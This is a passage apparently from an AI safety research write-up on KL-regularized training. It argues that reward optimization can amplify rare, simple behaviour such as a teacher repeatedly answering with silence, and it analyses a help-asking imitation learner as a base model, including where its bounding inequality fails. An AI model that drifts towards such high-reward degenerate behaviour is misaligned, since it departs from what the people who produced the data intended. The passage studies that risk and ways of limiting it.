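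A divergence of 10 units corresponds roughly to behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the trained policy is further from the people who produced the data than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the claim that training can amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show, but it doesn't test whether the policies with the highest reward are simple.

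They propose using the learner that asks for help as the starting point instead. When the true model is in its top set, its probability for each action is at most the person's, leaving aside the actions it asks about. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(policy ‖ learner) ≥ KL(policy ‖ person),

and any limit on the left side also applies to the right. The policy must be free to stop and ask, because the learner's own probabilities may sum to less than 1. Nobody has a practical way to approximate this learner for a large language model, and the inequality again depends on realizability. Once the learner that copies the fair-coin person has settled on the heads-leaning model, it gives heads a probability of 2/3, which is more than the person's 1/2, and the inequality no longer holds for every policy.
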